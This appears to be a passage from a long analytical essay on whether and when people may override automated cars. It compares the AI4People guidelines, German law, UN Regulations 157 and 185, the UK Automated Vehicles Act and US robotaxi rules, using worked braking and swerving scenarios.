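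Training should cover the system's purpose and limits, how to switch it on and off, and what happens in an emergency. Companies should adapt it to different groups of drivers, and new cars should offer a training mode for the first kilometres. This mode would help new owners, but it does not address Bainbridge's concern that manual skill fades over years without practice. Prompting owners to practise an override every few months might do more.

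The committee also extends autonomy to people outside the car. A pedestrian cannot override the car, but she can move more freely if she knows it has noticed her. Strips of light on the car could show this, with cool colours for distant obstacles and warm colours for near ones. The committee adds that researchers still have to find out which signals work best.

Where no immediate override is available, Lütge and colleagues want "general oversight" to remain possible at all times, though they consider live and total oversight impracticable and unwarranted. Their example is an organisation in each country that may inspect a car's code and data after a fatal crash. Such a body could find out why a car had not given up control, but it could not replace the override because it would act only after the crash.

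The committee asks policymakers to decide which override functions are acceptable and legitimate and when people may use them. It also wants standards for monitoring, training and handovers that are as global as possible. The guidelines thus leave open how a level 4 engineer can tell that an override undermines a safety mechanism.

### A shadow on the road at 50 km/h

Suppose a woman is riding through town in an automated car at 50 km/h when she sees the shadow of a tree on the road 25 metres ahead. The car has classified the shadow correctly, but she mistakes it for a child and wrenches the wheel to the left.

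In a level 3 car, the override has to work at once. If a user takes the wheel and the car swerves, she is now the driver. The swerve only frightens her if the next lane is empty, but if a motorcyclist is overtaking her, she may hit him, and the committee's rule does not allow the car to resist. UN Regulation 157, by contrast, lets the system suppress some steering input that would cause a collision.

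At level 4, suppose the car waits two seconds before it yields control. It travels 28 metres in that time, so it has passed the shadow before she can steer. She sees bare asphalt and lets go of the wheel. In this case, the delay keeps the motorcyclist safe, as the committee hoped.

The two-second delay works only if the car checks again when it ends. If the driver is still holding the wheel at an angle and the car starts to follow her steering, it will swerve two seconds late, when there is nothing to avoid. The engineers also have to decide what the car does during the delay. It could slow down gently and show her that it has registered her request. In a car whose steering wheel is mechanically linked to the road wheels, the steering motor would have to resist her hands to keep the car on course.

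If she is drunk, the car has to ask for confirmation before she can take over. If she needs three seconds to hear the question and answer it, the car travels another 42 metres, even without the lag, so the question effectively rules out an override in an emergency. Confirmation filters out accidental and impulsive overrides, but a drunk person can still confirm a bad decision. Any real protection has to come from the committee's other demand, that the car limit the override, but the committee does not say how. One sensible limit would be to let her stop the car but not steer it.

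### When the passenger is right

Now suppose the shape is a child whom the sensors have missed. On a dry road, a car braking hard (at 8 metres per second squared) stops from 50 km/h in about 12 metres. If the override works at once and the woman brakes, the car stops well short of the child. With a two-second lag, it reaches the child at full speed before she has any control. With that lag, braking can prevent a collision only if the child is at least 40 metres away when she acts. With a half-second lag, the distance is 19 metres. In the break-even calculation, a lag reduces both the harm from mistaken overrides and the benefit of justified ones, and it removes that benefit entirely when the hazard is close.

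A defender of the rule can reply that the time lag is only an example. The committee requires that an override not undermine the car's safety mechanisms, and it calls a lag "one helpful factor" in achieving this. A carmaker could let the brake pedal work at once and delay only the steering. Braking keeps the car in its lane, and the system can measure how closely the vehicle behind is following and brake as hard as that distance allows. This would save the child at 25 metres and still prevent the swerve into the motorcyclist. It would not help a driver who could avoid a crash only by steering, so the rule would still allow some crashes of this kind in return for fewer mistaken swerves. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often level 4 passengers are right to override, which the takeover experiments do not measure.

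A conditional override also needs somebody to decide whether the condition holds, and in an emergency only the car is fast enough. The car can check whether the woman's manoeuvre would hit anything without deciding whether she is right about the child. This check may work even if the car's judgement has failed, as she believes, because a system that has missed a child ahead may still detect a motorcycle alongside. If the next lane is free, the car can let her swerve even if it has not detected the child. A check like this would be better than a fixed lag, which delays good and bad overrides alike.

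In their section on fairness, Lütge and colleagues propose that cars estimate harm from the type and speed of the road users involved and the angle of a collision, without regard to age or gender. A car could apply the same estimate to an override. This fails when a child and a motorcyclist are both present but the car has detected only one of them, because it then counts only that one and refuses the override. No design can remove this problem as long as the car has the final decision. Carmakers could at least record every refused override in the black box that the committee already recommends, so that investigators can find out how often the passenger was right.

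### The drunk driver as fallback

The condition for impaired drivers makes most sense at level 4, where the car can finish the trip or stop without anyone's help. At level 3 the driver is the fallback, but the committee's condition applies only to overrides, not to takeovers that the car requests. A level 3 car could therefore question a drunk driver who asks for control, then request that she take over a minute later when it reaches the end of its design domain.

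The committee also does not say whether a drunk level 3 driver may still override the system "at any time" or is subject to the limit for impaired people. The limit presumably prevails, since it would otherwise have no effect at level 3.

Ideally, the car would not rely on an unfit driver at all. If she fails the check before the trip, level 3 should not be available. This is safe only if she can't drive manually either, since a drunk driver is more dangerous without automation than with it. If she becomes unfit during the trip, through illness or medication for instance, the car should respond as it would to an ignored takeover request and bring itself to a minimal risk condition. Lütge and colleagues describe how a car might do this, by keeping its lane for a while, leaving more room around it and slowing to a standstill. They think regulators still have to define when this should happen,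 and mention a driver who has had a stroke. Extending this to drunkenness would remove the contradiction, but it would require more of a level 3 car than the definition of the level does.

### One rule for very different vehicles

The committee's rule for level 4 does not distinguish between family cars with a steering wheel, robotaxis without one, and cars that park themselves with nobody on board to override them.

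The German carmakers' association (VDA, 2021) raised a similar problem with Germany's draft law on level 4 driving. It argued that rules written for shuttles could not sensibly apply to privately owned "dual mode" cars, which people can also drive themselves. It gave the example of automated valet parking, where in some cases the sensors that observe the surroundings are all in the car park. Any useful override there would have to stop the car from outside.

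The committee's endnote on interfaces belongs to the level 5 rule, but its reasoning applies equally well to level 4. A manufacturer could fit a steering wheel in a family car and a stop button in a robotaxi, and give a car park's operator a remote control. This flexibility keeps the level 4 rule workable, but the rule then no longer determines who may intervene or what they can make the car do.

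### Parallels in German law

The influence of the guidelines is hard to trace. The Technical University of Munich's research portal lists 18 Scopus citations for Lütge and colleagues' paper. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI*, a 2025 survey, includes the guidelines among other frameworks, but under the title of a summit declaration. Its entry paraphrases the paper's abstract and does not mention the override rule.

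Germany's law on autonomous driving, passed in July 2021, partly agrees with the committee. It was the first national framework for level 4, and it requires a "technical supervisor" outside the car. According to the Library of Congress (2021), this supervisor must be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time. The law firm Luther explains that the legislature needed someone to replace the absent driver because international standards call for a human who can deactivate a driverless vehicle. The committee had instead imagined a driver inside the car, whose override might take effect only after a time lag.

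The German law also makes some human interventions conditional on safety. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) report in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* that a level 4 car must counteract any manoeuvre by the supervisor that would threaten other road users. The car must therefore assess the supervisor's manoeuvres, much as it does under the committee's rule. An amendment to the bill, printed by the Bundestag, also has the supervisor check manoeuvres proposed by the car. She should authorise an alternative manoeuvre only if the car's data allow her to assess the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger road safety.

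These similarities do not show that the legislature followed the committee. The Library of Congress reports that the government's explanatory memorandum credits the German ethics commission for the law's rules on unavoidable accidents. At level 3, German law closely matches the committee's rule, since, according to the law firm Ashurst, a human must be able to seize control at all times. But Germany had introduced that requirement in 2017, so the committee may have generalised from it. A research paper that the Bundestag published in 2026 still divides the subject the same way, discussing level 3 under the driver's rights and duties and level 4 under the technical supervisor.

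Kriebitz and colleagues call the 2021 law a proof of concept. It is aimed mainly at companies and public transport, and it excludes broad use in remote areas because the supervisor needs a stable mobile connection to the car. They expect lawmakers will have to change it considerably before it suits private traffic. The law therefore offers little guidance on the private level 4 car with a steering wheel, where the committee's time lag would matter most.

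## Rules on overrides in cars that still have a driver, 2017–2026

The AI4People committee asked policymakers to decide when people may use an override. Germany had done so for cars with a driver four years earlier, by amending its Road Traffic Act. *Revision of the Road Traffic Act Almost Paves the Way for Automated*, by the reinsurer Gen Re, dates the vote in the lower house of parliament to late March 2017, and the changes took effect on 21 June. The German ethics commission presented its report on 20 June, after the vote, so the override in the Act cannot have come from that report.

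### "At any time" in the German Road Traffic Act

Section 1a lets drivers use "highly and fully automated" functions if the car meets certain technical conditions, which are summarised in *New legal rules automated driving* by the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The system must steer, control the speed and obey the traffic rules. It must detect when the driver has to take over, warn her in good time, and alert her if she uses it in a way that conflicts with its description. She must be able to override it manually or deactivate it at any time.

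Taken literally, the word "or" means that a car whose steering wheel doesn't respond to the driver could still comply if it had a working off switch. Ashurst's version of the list mentions only deactivation. A driver with two seconds to avoid a strip of tyre would much rather be able to steer than have to find a switch. The list contains no exception for an override that would cause a crash.

Lawyers disagree about which cars the Act covers. Gen Re applies it to levels 3 and 4, and Ashurst to level 3. Gleiss Lutz notes that the Act defines highly and fully automated functions together, and thinks the legislature did this deliberately. In either case there must always be a driver, according to the German Federal Government's *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice*. If Gen Re is right, the Act requires that a driver in a level 4 car be able to override the system at any time,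 whereas AI4People would accept a time lag.

The driver remains legally in control while the system drives, although she may turn her attention away from the road. Section 1b requires her to stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system prompts her. She must also take over when she recognises, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

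This second duty applies even when the car has not issued a takeover request. For example, if snow covers the lane markings and the system was not designed for snow, the driver has to notice and intervene. Overriding the system is then a duty as well as a freedom. It is hard to say what should be obvious to a driver whom the same law allows to look away. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin hold that users have a duty to intervene only if they have a real chance to do so, which is probably the case in a gradual snowfall but not when a lorry suddenly loses its load.

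### Steering, braking and accelerating under UN Regulation 157

The German list does not specify how hard a driver must turn the wheel before the car yields. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is much more detailed but covers only automated lane keeping, a level 3 function. It restricts the function to motorways and similar roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The first version limited the system to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' amendment tracking page, *UN R157* (2021), the series in force since 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes.

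The regulation distinguishes an override from a deactivation, which switches the system off. In an override, the driver's input takes priority over the system's steering or speed control while the system stays active, so a driver can override one part of the driving without taking on all of it.

Under paragraph 6.3.1, turning the wheel overrides the system only above a threshold of force and duration, set to filter out accidental input. The threshold has to vary with the driver's attentiveness, among other things. The car can treat the driver as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or making head movements directed at the driving. The regulation gives no figures for the threshold, so each manufacturer has to justify its own to the organisation that tests the car.

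Presumably an attentive driver who checks the mirror and then steers would get control quickly, while someone who jerks the wheel with her eyes on a tablet would have to pull harder or for longer. This partly meets the BMW engineers' demand that a system yield only to an explicit intention. But a car at 110 km/h covers 15 metres in every half second that the override is delayed. If the driver is holding the wheel and the car does not suppress her steering, the override also deactivates the system.

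A driver who brakes harder than the system overrides its speed control. If she is holding the wheel, the system switches off. If she isn't, it keeps steering and issues a takeover request, so that the car is still being steered if she brakes in a panic.

The rule for the accelerator is stricter. Pressing it may override the speed control, but must not stop the system from meeting the regulation's other requirements, including avoiding foreseeable and preventable collisions. A car that complies with Regulation 157 should therefore still brake if the driver leaves a foot on the accelerator with her hands off the wheel. George McGee's Tesla did not brake under these conditions in the Key Largo crash.

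Switching on the indicator also triggers a takeover request. This suits a driver who wants to overtake, because the car prepares to give her control when she signals. The off switch needs protection against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press. The car must also ensure that the driver is in control of the steering when the system switches off.

Once the system is off, the car must not switch automatically to lesser assistance that keeps steering or controlling the speed. Otherwise, a driver who has just taken over might believe the car is doing more than it is. Emergency braking and stability control stay on, so the car may still brake for an obstacle the driver misses.

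### Ten seconds to respond

When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand". For a planned event such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned one, such as roadworks, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem. The regulation also requires on-board displays to suspend other activities, such as playing a film. If the driver has not taken over, the car must escalate the demand and add a warning the driver can feel, no later than four seconds after the demand begins.

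The car keeps driving after it asks the driver to take over. If she hasn't responded after at least ten seconds, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a standstill. Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in experiments, and a driver who needs longer can still take control while the car is slowing down.

During the manoeuvre the car aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h it would travel about 360 metres in the ten seconds and another 160 metres while stopping. The car turns on its hazard lights, and after it stops the driver must restart the engine before using the system again. If the system or the vehicle fails severely, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately.

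This procedure depends on somebody being able to respond, so the car must also monitor the driver. It issues a takeover request if she leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt. It must also detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the previous 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns her and issues a takeover request no more than 15 seconds later. These checks prevent her from sleeping, but none of them measures sobriety, and a drunk driver who blinks and moves her head could pass them.

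### When the car may refuse

According to the introduction to Regulation 157, the driver can override the system "at any time". But under paragraph 6.3.6, the system may reduce or suppress the effect of any driver input if it has detected an imminent collision risk caused by that input. A collision risk is imminent if the car could not avoid the collision by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared.

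The car may resist steering that would cause a crash, but not merely because it has detected no reason for the driver to steer. If she swerves around a strip of tyre into an empty lane, the car has to let her, even if it has not detected the tyre. If a motorcyclist is alongside, it may resist. The regulation does not require the car to resist, so a manufacturer may build one that always yields. Unlike the AI4People rule, the regulation accepts a safety condition on overrides even at level 3.

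A separate provision, paragraph 6.2.5.3, allows the car to delay deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre, in which it brakes hard or evades an obstacle, until the danger has passed. If the driver turns the wheel sharply during an emergency stop, a case the German ethics commission left unclear, the system may stay active and keep braking. The driver's steering probably still takes priority unless it would cause a collision, because the paragraph delays only the deactivation.

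A manufacturer that uses these permissions sells a car that its driver cannot always override or switch off. Such a car conflicts with a literal reading of the German Act but is easier to reconcile with the Vienna Convention, whose 2014 amendment accepts systems that conform to UN technical regulations.

The car must also record takeover requests, deactivations, and every case in which it reduced or suppressed the driver's input. Each entry gives the reason, the date and the time to within a second, and events with the same timestamp must be kept in the order they occurred. In a passenger car, the data must survive a serious crash.

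Investigators can therefore find out that a car refused its driver's command. They cannot tell from the required entries whether the driver was right, because the entries do not describe the surrounding traffic. To estimate the share of justified overrides in the break-even calculation, a researcher would have to combine the entries with recordings from the car's sensors.

### The user-in-charge in the United Kingdom

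British law concentrates on who is legally responsible for the driving. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it has a feature that is intended to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. Regulators assess this for particular locations and circumstances. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, defines a "user-in-charge" as a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so while an authorised feature drives.

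The definition depends on a person's ability to take control, but the liability rules do not regulate the override. The authorisation must specify how people engage and disengage each feature, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Any threshold for overriding by turning the wheel, or any rule allowing the car to refuse an override, would have to come from the technical requirements.

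The user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives itself. The Act otherwise treats her as the driver, including for her condition and qualifications, so she cannot defend a drink-driving charge by showing that the car was driving itself. Her duties continue even if she moves to the back seat, until someone else takes charge or the feature is off.

The driver's immunity ends when the car has issued a transition demand and the transition period has run out. The road safety body PACTS (2024) describes this as a timed demand that she take control. If she ignores it and a driving offence follows, she can be liable, unless the offence results from the car breaching certain conditions of its authorisation. She also loses the immunity if she tampers with the equipment to make the automated driving feature work where it is not authorised.

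The Act's rule is more complicated when she takes control on her own initiative. Suppose the car drifts towards a barrier, and she grabs the wheel and clips another car. She keeps her immunity if the offence results from what the car did while she was the user-in-charge, provided her own driving afterwards did not fall below the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. A court can therefore consider how little time she had. But if she mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and swerves into a motorcyclist, the crash results from her own steering, and she is responsible for it like any other driver.

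The law thus protects a user who responds competently to the car's mistake, but not one who overrides the car mistakenly. This is fair to the motorcyclist, but it gives a cautious user a reason not to take over until the car issues a takeover request, even when she thinks something is wrong. The German duty to act on obvious circumstances gives her a reason to take over without waiting for a request.

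Section 51 also requires a criminal defendant who relies on the immunity to prove that she was the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the transition period had not ended, so a reliable record of handovers is important for her defence. Section 46, which defines the user-in-charge, was not in force when the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* received royal assent, and the official edition still marks some of the Act's provisions as prospective.

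### The new UN regulation on automated driving systems

In June 2026 the UNECE forum for vehicle rules approved two parallel texts, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types under a 1958 agreement, including the EU members, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Each country in that group decides separately whether and how to put it into law, as the law firm Covington explains in Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

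Regulation 185 can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. In a formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do so. Connected Automated Driving, in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote.

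Regulation 185 covers level 3 and above, in vehicles from quadricycles to lorries and buses. It relies more on a "safety case" than on fixed tests. In the safety case, the manufacturer sets out claims, arguments and evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor the system and report significant safety events.

Inside Global Tech lists safeguards against foreseeable misuse among the requirements, such as "disabling manual controls when the ADS [automated driving system] is active". If manufacturers may do this in a car with a driver, the approach is nearly the reverse of the German one, because it treats the human's access to the controls as a hazard to design against. A car with a locked wheel and a working off switch could still combine the two approaches. However, the example comes from a short summary of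 the draft, and Covington is imprecise in places. It groups Regulation 157 with driver-assistance rules, although that regulation describes itself as the first step towards regulating automated driving systems.

Negotiating documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs show that in May 2026 the experts' working group listed deactivation among the existing provisions that need amendment or improvement. The draft guidance also covers where a user looks. Under a proposal by the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Canada and the European Transport Safety Council, the relevant area includes the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments, and the situation determines whether looking at one of these is enough. Checking where users look could help with the missed shoulder checks that Gold and colleagues observed.

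In another proposal, the European Commission asks manufacturers to test their systems on a range of people like those who will use them, not only on engineers, and encourages them to explain how they chose the number of participants. This would improve on much of the takeover research, in which carmakers' employees and trained test drivers are common participants. A manufacturer could then use evidence about ordinary customers to support its decision to lock the controls or leave them open.

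Police officers may also need to overrule a car. The United Kingdom proposed guidance that would require systems to have strategies for responding to an officer's instructions, such as to pull over or avoid a road. A car could hand control to its fallback user, if it has one. Manufacturers could also rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive.

### China's guidelines and mandatory standard

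China's ethics guidelines of 23 July 2025 assign responsibility according to the level of automation, and in August 2026 China announced a mandatory standard for levels 3 and 4. Assigning responsibility does not alone determine who may take control. For example, a level 3 user could be responsible for answering takeover requests whether or not she could take control at other times.

China's standard probably has much in common with the UN texts. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative said its national regulation was based on the draft global technical regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). If that regulation is the rule announced in August, Chinese carmakers may face more specific requirements for human takeover than the UN draft contains.

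### The same swerve under different rules

| Rules | Who may override | When | When the car may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Road Traffic Act, 2017 | The driver | At any time, by override or deactivation | The list of conditions has no exception |
| UN Regulation 157 | The driver | At any time, above a threshold for steering | When her input would cause an imminent collision; it may also delay deactivation in an emergency manoeuvre |
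| UK Automated Vehicles Act, 2024 | The user-in-charge | As the authorisation specifies for each feature | Left to the technical requirements |
| UN Regulation 185, not yet in force | Depends on the feature and its user | Depends on the design and its safety case | Possibly whenever the system is active, if the manufacturer disables the controls |

Suppose the woman looks up from her film at 110 km/h, sees what she takes for a strip of tyre, and swerves while a motorcyclist is overtaking her. Read literally, the German Act requires the car to let her swerve. Under Regulation 157, the car may hold its course, provided it has detected the motorcyclist. British law would not protect her from prosecution if the car yielded and the tyre turned out to be a shadow. If the controls were locked, she could not swerve.

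If the tyre was real and the car had missed it, locked controls would also have stopped her from braking. Regulation 157 would have let her brake even with the motorcyclist alongside, unless braking was about to cause a collision, for instance with a lorry close behind.

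## Cars without a driver and the promise of full automation, 2014–2026

Override rules for cars with a driver assume that someone on board can drive. Google dropped this assumption in May 2014, when it presented a two-seat prototype without a steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. Passengers had one button to start the trip and another to stop the car in an emergency. Google had previously let employees ride in cars that drove themselves on the motorway, and its cameras recorded some of them napping or busy with their phones. The company decided that people in that state could not take over safely and abandoned designs that relied on them to do so.

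### California's requirement for a licensed driver

California already required manual controls in test cars, so Google fitted the prototype with a removable steering wheel and pedals. In December 2015 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles published draft rules for the public use of automated cars. Every car would need controls and a licensed driver on board who could take over. Cars designed to run without a driver would have to wait for later rules.

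Google objected to the draft, as did disabled people and their organisations. That October, Steve Mahan, who is blind, had ridden alone through Austin, Texas, in Google's prototype. Under the draft he would have needed a licensed driver with him, as in any other car. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog supported the draft because it doubted that the technology was ready, and Google's own test record gave some support to that doubt.

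Between September 2014 and November 2015, Google's test drivers took control 69 times in situations the company classed as relevant to safety. Google replayed these in a simulator and found the car would have hit something in 13 of them, or 19 per cent. Under many assumptions in the break-even calculation, that share is high enough for an attentive driver's overrides to do more good than harm. But Google had left out the takeovers it considered routine, so the share among all overrides was lower. The test drivers were also trained and watching the road. A steering wheel would not have given Mahan the same protection, because he could not have seen the danger.

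In February 2016 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, told Google that it would treat the driving software as the driver for several federal standards. Google had argued that giving passengers controls could be dangerous, since they might try to overrule the software. However, the brake standard explicitly required a foot-operated brake, and NHTSA could not remove that requirement through interpretation.

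California stopped requiring a driver in automated cars in April 2018, when new rules took effect. A company testing cars without a driver had to maintain a communication link between the car and a remote operator, and give the police a plan for dealing with the vehicle.

### Deciding how to drive and deciding how to live

Fossa (2022) argues in *Autonomy and Automation* that both sides of the dispute in California, which seems to set control against mobility, can appeal to personal autonomy. He finds two different ideas in that principle as it appears in the European experts' report of 2020. One is self-determination in driving decisions, meaning control over how the car gets to its destination. The other is the freedom to pursue a good life through mobility.

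Driving involves many small decisions, some of them personal or moral. A driver loses one of these decisions if she cannot override a speed control even in an emergency. A passenger loses one if the car's makers set its distance from cyclists, or if the car picks the route when she wants to avoid certain roads to protect her privacy. More speculatively, someone other than the passenger might set the values by which the car distributes harm in an unavoidable crash. Fossa worries that designers and policymakers will end up making personal decisions that they have no right or special competence to make. If autonomy means control over such decisions, that is a reason to prefer conditional automation (level 3), in which the human and the system share the driving.

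If autonomy means the freedom to live as one chooses, it is a reason to automate driving fully. People who cannot drive because of an impairment could travel by themselves. Everybody else could use the journey as they liked and would be less tied to living near their work. Both benefits require the car to do all the driving, because people who cannot drive are poorly placed to share the task and people who have to supervise the car gain no free time. On this view, Fossa writes, human intervention should be "increasingly automated away".

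He does not rank the two kinds of autonomy. He concludes that the principle is too ambiguous for engineers to use in deciding which kind of car to build, and that in the meantime they should look for specific threats to autonomy and reduce the harm.

The conflict is real for the steering wheel, but a person can make some driving decisions without driving. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, use a scheme by the traffic psychologist John Michon that helps to show this. At the strategic level, a person plans the trip and chooses the route. At the tactical level, she decides on manoeuvres such as overtaking or stopping. At the operational level, she turns the wheel and presses the pedals. Only the operational level always requires a driver's physical skills. For example, a blind passenger can decide that she wants the car to stop, even though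 she cannot judge whether it is safe to overtake.

Route choice belongs to both kinds of autonomy. Santoni de Sio and Fossa list it among the driving decisions that automation threatens, but Michon's scheme puts it at the strategic level, which they associate with the good life. A passenger who can change the route gains some of both kinds, whether or not she can drive.

### Routes, settings and a stop button

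Letting passengers choose the route has drawbacks, as philosophers and engineers in Milan found when they worked through an example in *Operationalising the Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Fossa, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2022). If cars plan their own routes and share them, each car can predict the others better, and a control centre can spread traffic and save energy. But a passenger may not want to pass her former partner's house, or to cross a private area where somebody collects data without her consent. Letting her choose the route would respect these wishes, but it would make traffic less predictable and the interface more complicated.

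Fossa and colleagues propose that designers ask four things about any function of this kind: whether it should stay under the user's control, what that control would involve, how it would affect goals such as safety and inclusion, and whether it is feasible. They do not settle whether users should choose the route. Offering two or three acceptable routes would probably satisfy most personal reasons for wanting a choice while keeping traffic fairly predictable.

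Preference settings give passengers more influence over the driving itself, for instance by letting them choose a gentler style or more distance from cyclists. Fossa considers it "at least uncertain" whether such indirect control would be enough. One reason for doubt is that people choose settings in advance for types of situation, but usually object to what the car is doing now. A passenger who has chosen gentle braking, for example, still can't do anything when she feels sick on the motorway.

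Passenger settings also cannot cover the most serious decisions. If each passenger chose how her car should distribute harm in a crash, the combined choices might systematically endanger cyclists or elderly people. Santoni de Sio and Fossa therefore think a parliament or government may have to decide these questions, with everyone able to influence the decision. They treat this influence as a third dimension of autonomy.

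A stop function resolves more of the conflict than settings do because it lets the passenger make one tactical decision when she wants to, even if she cannot drive. But it does nothing for people who value driving for its own sake. Santoni de Sio and Fossa note that for such people manual driving is part of a good life, so full automation can restrict the second kind of autonomy as well as the first.

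These people can keep driving ordinary cars as long as the law lets them. In *Societal and cultural aspects and ethics protocols for future ADAS development*, a report for an EU research project on driver assistance, Baumann, Brändle and colleagues (2019) follow the German ethics commission and treat the loss of the override as an argument only against compulsory automation. That answer works less well for someone who cannot drive. If she distrusts the robotaxi, she cannot drive herself instead, so she has a stronger claim to some control inside the robotaxi.

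Baumann and colleagues also question the ethics of designs that preserve a feeling of control if that control is an illusion meant to win acceptance. A stop button that only sends a message to a busy call centre would come close to such an illusion.

Whether disabled passengers can use a stop function depends on its design. A blind passenger needs speech or a button she can feel, a deaf passenger cannot rely on a voice line, and a wheelchair user may be unable to get out where the car stops. Santoni de Sio and Fossa warn that automation will not deliver inclusion if companies develop it mainly for wealthy, able-bodied drivers. Fossa (2024), in *Autonomia, automazione, mediazione*, argues that focusing narrowly on automated vehicles can protect autonomy only in part and calls for a broader ethics of transport, which for wheelchair users would include kerbs.

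### Who replaces the driver in European law

The Vienna Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since Article 34bis came into force in July 2022, a vehicle satisfies this requirement while it uses an automated driving system that complies with the applicable technical rules and with national law on how such vehicles operate. This applies only in the country whose rules the system meets, so a shuttle that is legal in one country may be illegal across the border. Article 34bis does not mention an override, which leaves states considerable freedom to decide who, if anyone, must be able to stop the vehicle.

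Germany had already decided this in its Act of 2021. The technical supervisor can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle, but does not steer it and need not watch it all the time. If the supervisor deactivates the automated driving, the vehicle puts itself into a minimal risk condition. Whenever it enters that condition, the supervisor must contact the people on board.

The driver's override has become a remote supervisor's power to permit or halt what the vehicle does. This power is of little use when a child runs into the road, because the supervisor may not be watching that vehicle and would have to react over a mobile connection.

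EU Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, also requires the vehicle to give its occupants a means of requesting a minimal risk manoeuvre that brings it to a stop. This requirement is much like the stop function in the European Commission's 2020 White Paper, and far weaker than the French committee's demand for a manual mode in every private vehicle.

According to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần*, the EU rules so far allow at most 1,500 driverless vehicles per model to be registered each year, but Tesla plans to build a million Cybercab robotaxis a year near Berlin from 2029.

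### Zoox, Tesla and the American brake pedal

In Europe, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. In the United States, the maker certifies its own vehicles and NHTSA checks afterwards, as Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* explains. Texas requires neither a human driver nor a driving licence while an automated system is on. The main obstacle there is the federal equipment standards, which assume that someone is driving. They cover the foot-operated brake, mirrors, controls within the driver's reach and warning lights visible to the driver.

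Waymo, Google's former car project, has not needed the exemptions that Zoox has because its cars still have a steering wheel and pedals, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. But Waymo does not let passengers use these controls, so they may have no more of an override than passengers in a robotaxi without a steering wheel.

Zoox, owned by Amazon, has built a robotaxi with neither. In August 2025 it received an exemption for demonstrations. Centrum.cz reports that Zoox had to remove or cover all statements that its vehicles fully met the federal standards. That month it also applied for an exemption to operate commercially. In the application, summarised in the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), Zoox says the vehicle has no brake pedal because a human is never meant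 to operate it.

NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. It found that full compliance would prevent Zoox from deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. Zoox may add up to 2,500 vehicles a year, and NHTSA will issue operating authorisations that it can widen as the technology matures. The agency has warned that it will withdraw the exemption if safety problems appear, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox just won the first US OK to charge for rides*.

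The exemption is little evidence of how well the software drives. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes NHTSA as acknowledging that there are "no performance requirements" for a system that replaces a human driver, and that it cannot demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption. The agency can check whether the robotaxi stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal, but that comparison does not show whether a passenger can make it stop. NHTSA is working with technical experts from an SAE consortium on performance standards for automated vehicles, which they hope to develop within three years. These could include a standard for passenger controls.

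Tesla declared that the two-seat Cybercab meets all applicable standards, rather than applying for an exemption, and began charging for rides in Austin on 3 September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles to examine, among other things, how far Tesla's certification relied on treating some standards as inapplicable. A week later it sent Tesla 21 questions, including whether the company had tested the Cybercab with a steering wheel and pedals that it then removed.

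Tesla answered, but Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found no information in the public version of Tesla's response. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, quoted in Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*, sees no reasonable interpretation of the standards under which the Cybercab could comply. NHTSA had not found a violation by early November, and it may change the standards before the dispute ends. Abraham, in *Tesla's Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin*, reports that NHTSA has begun eight rulemakings on equipment such as brake pedals and mirrors, though the existing standards apply until it finishes them.

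The only substantial document Tesla made public is a 30-page guide for emergency services. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that rescuers can move a Cybercab with its touchscreen after an outside camera has verified their identification. The car therefore has a manual control, but Tesla reserves it for rescuers.

### What passengers and remote staff can do

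A Waymo passenger can change the destination, speak to a support agent or press a button to request a stop, and the car then looks for a suitable place to pull over. The car does not let passengers pick a lane, brake harder or steer.

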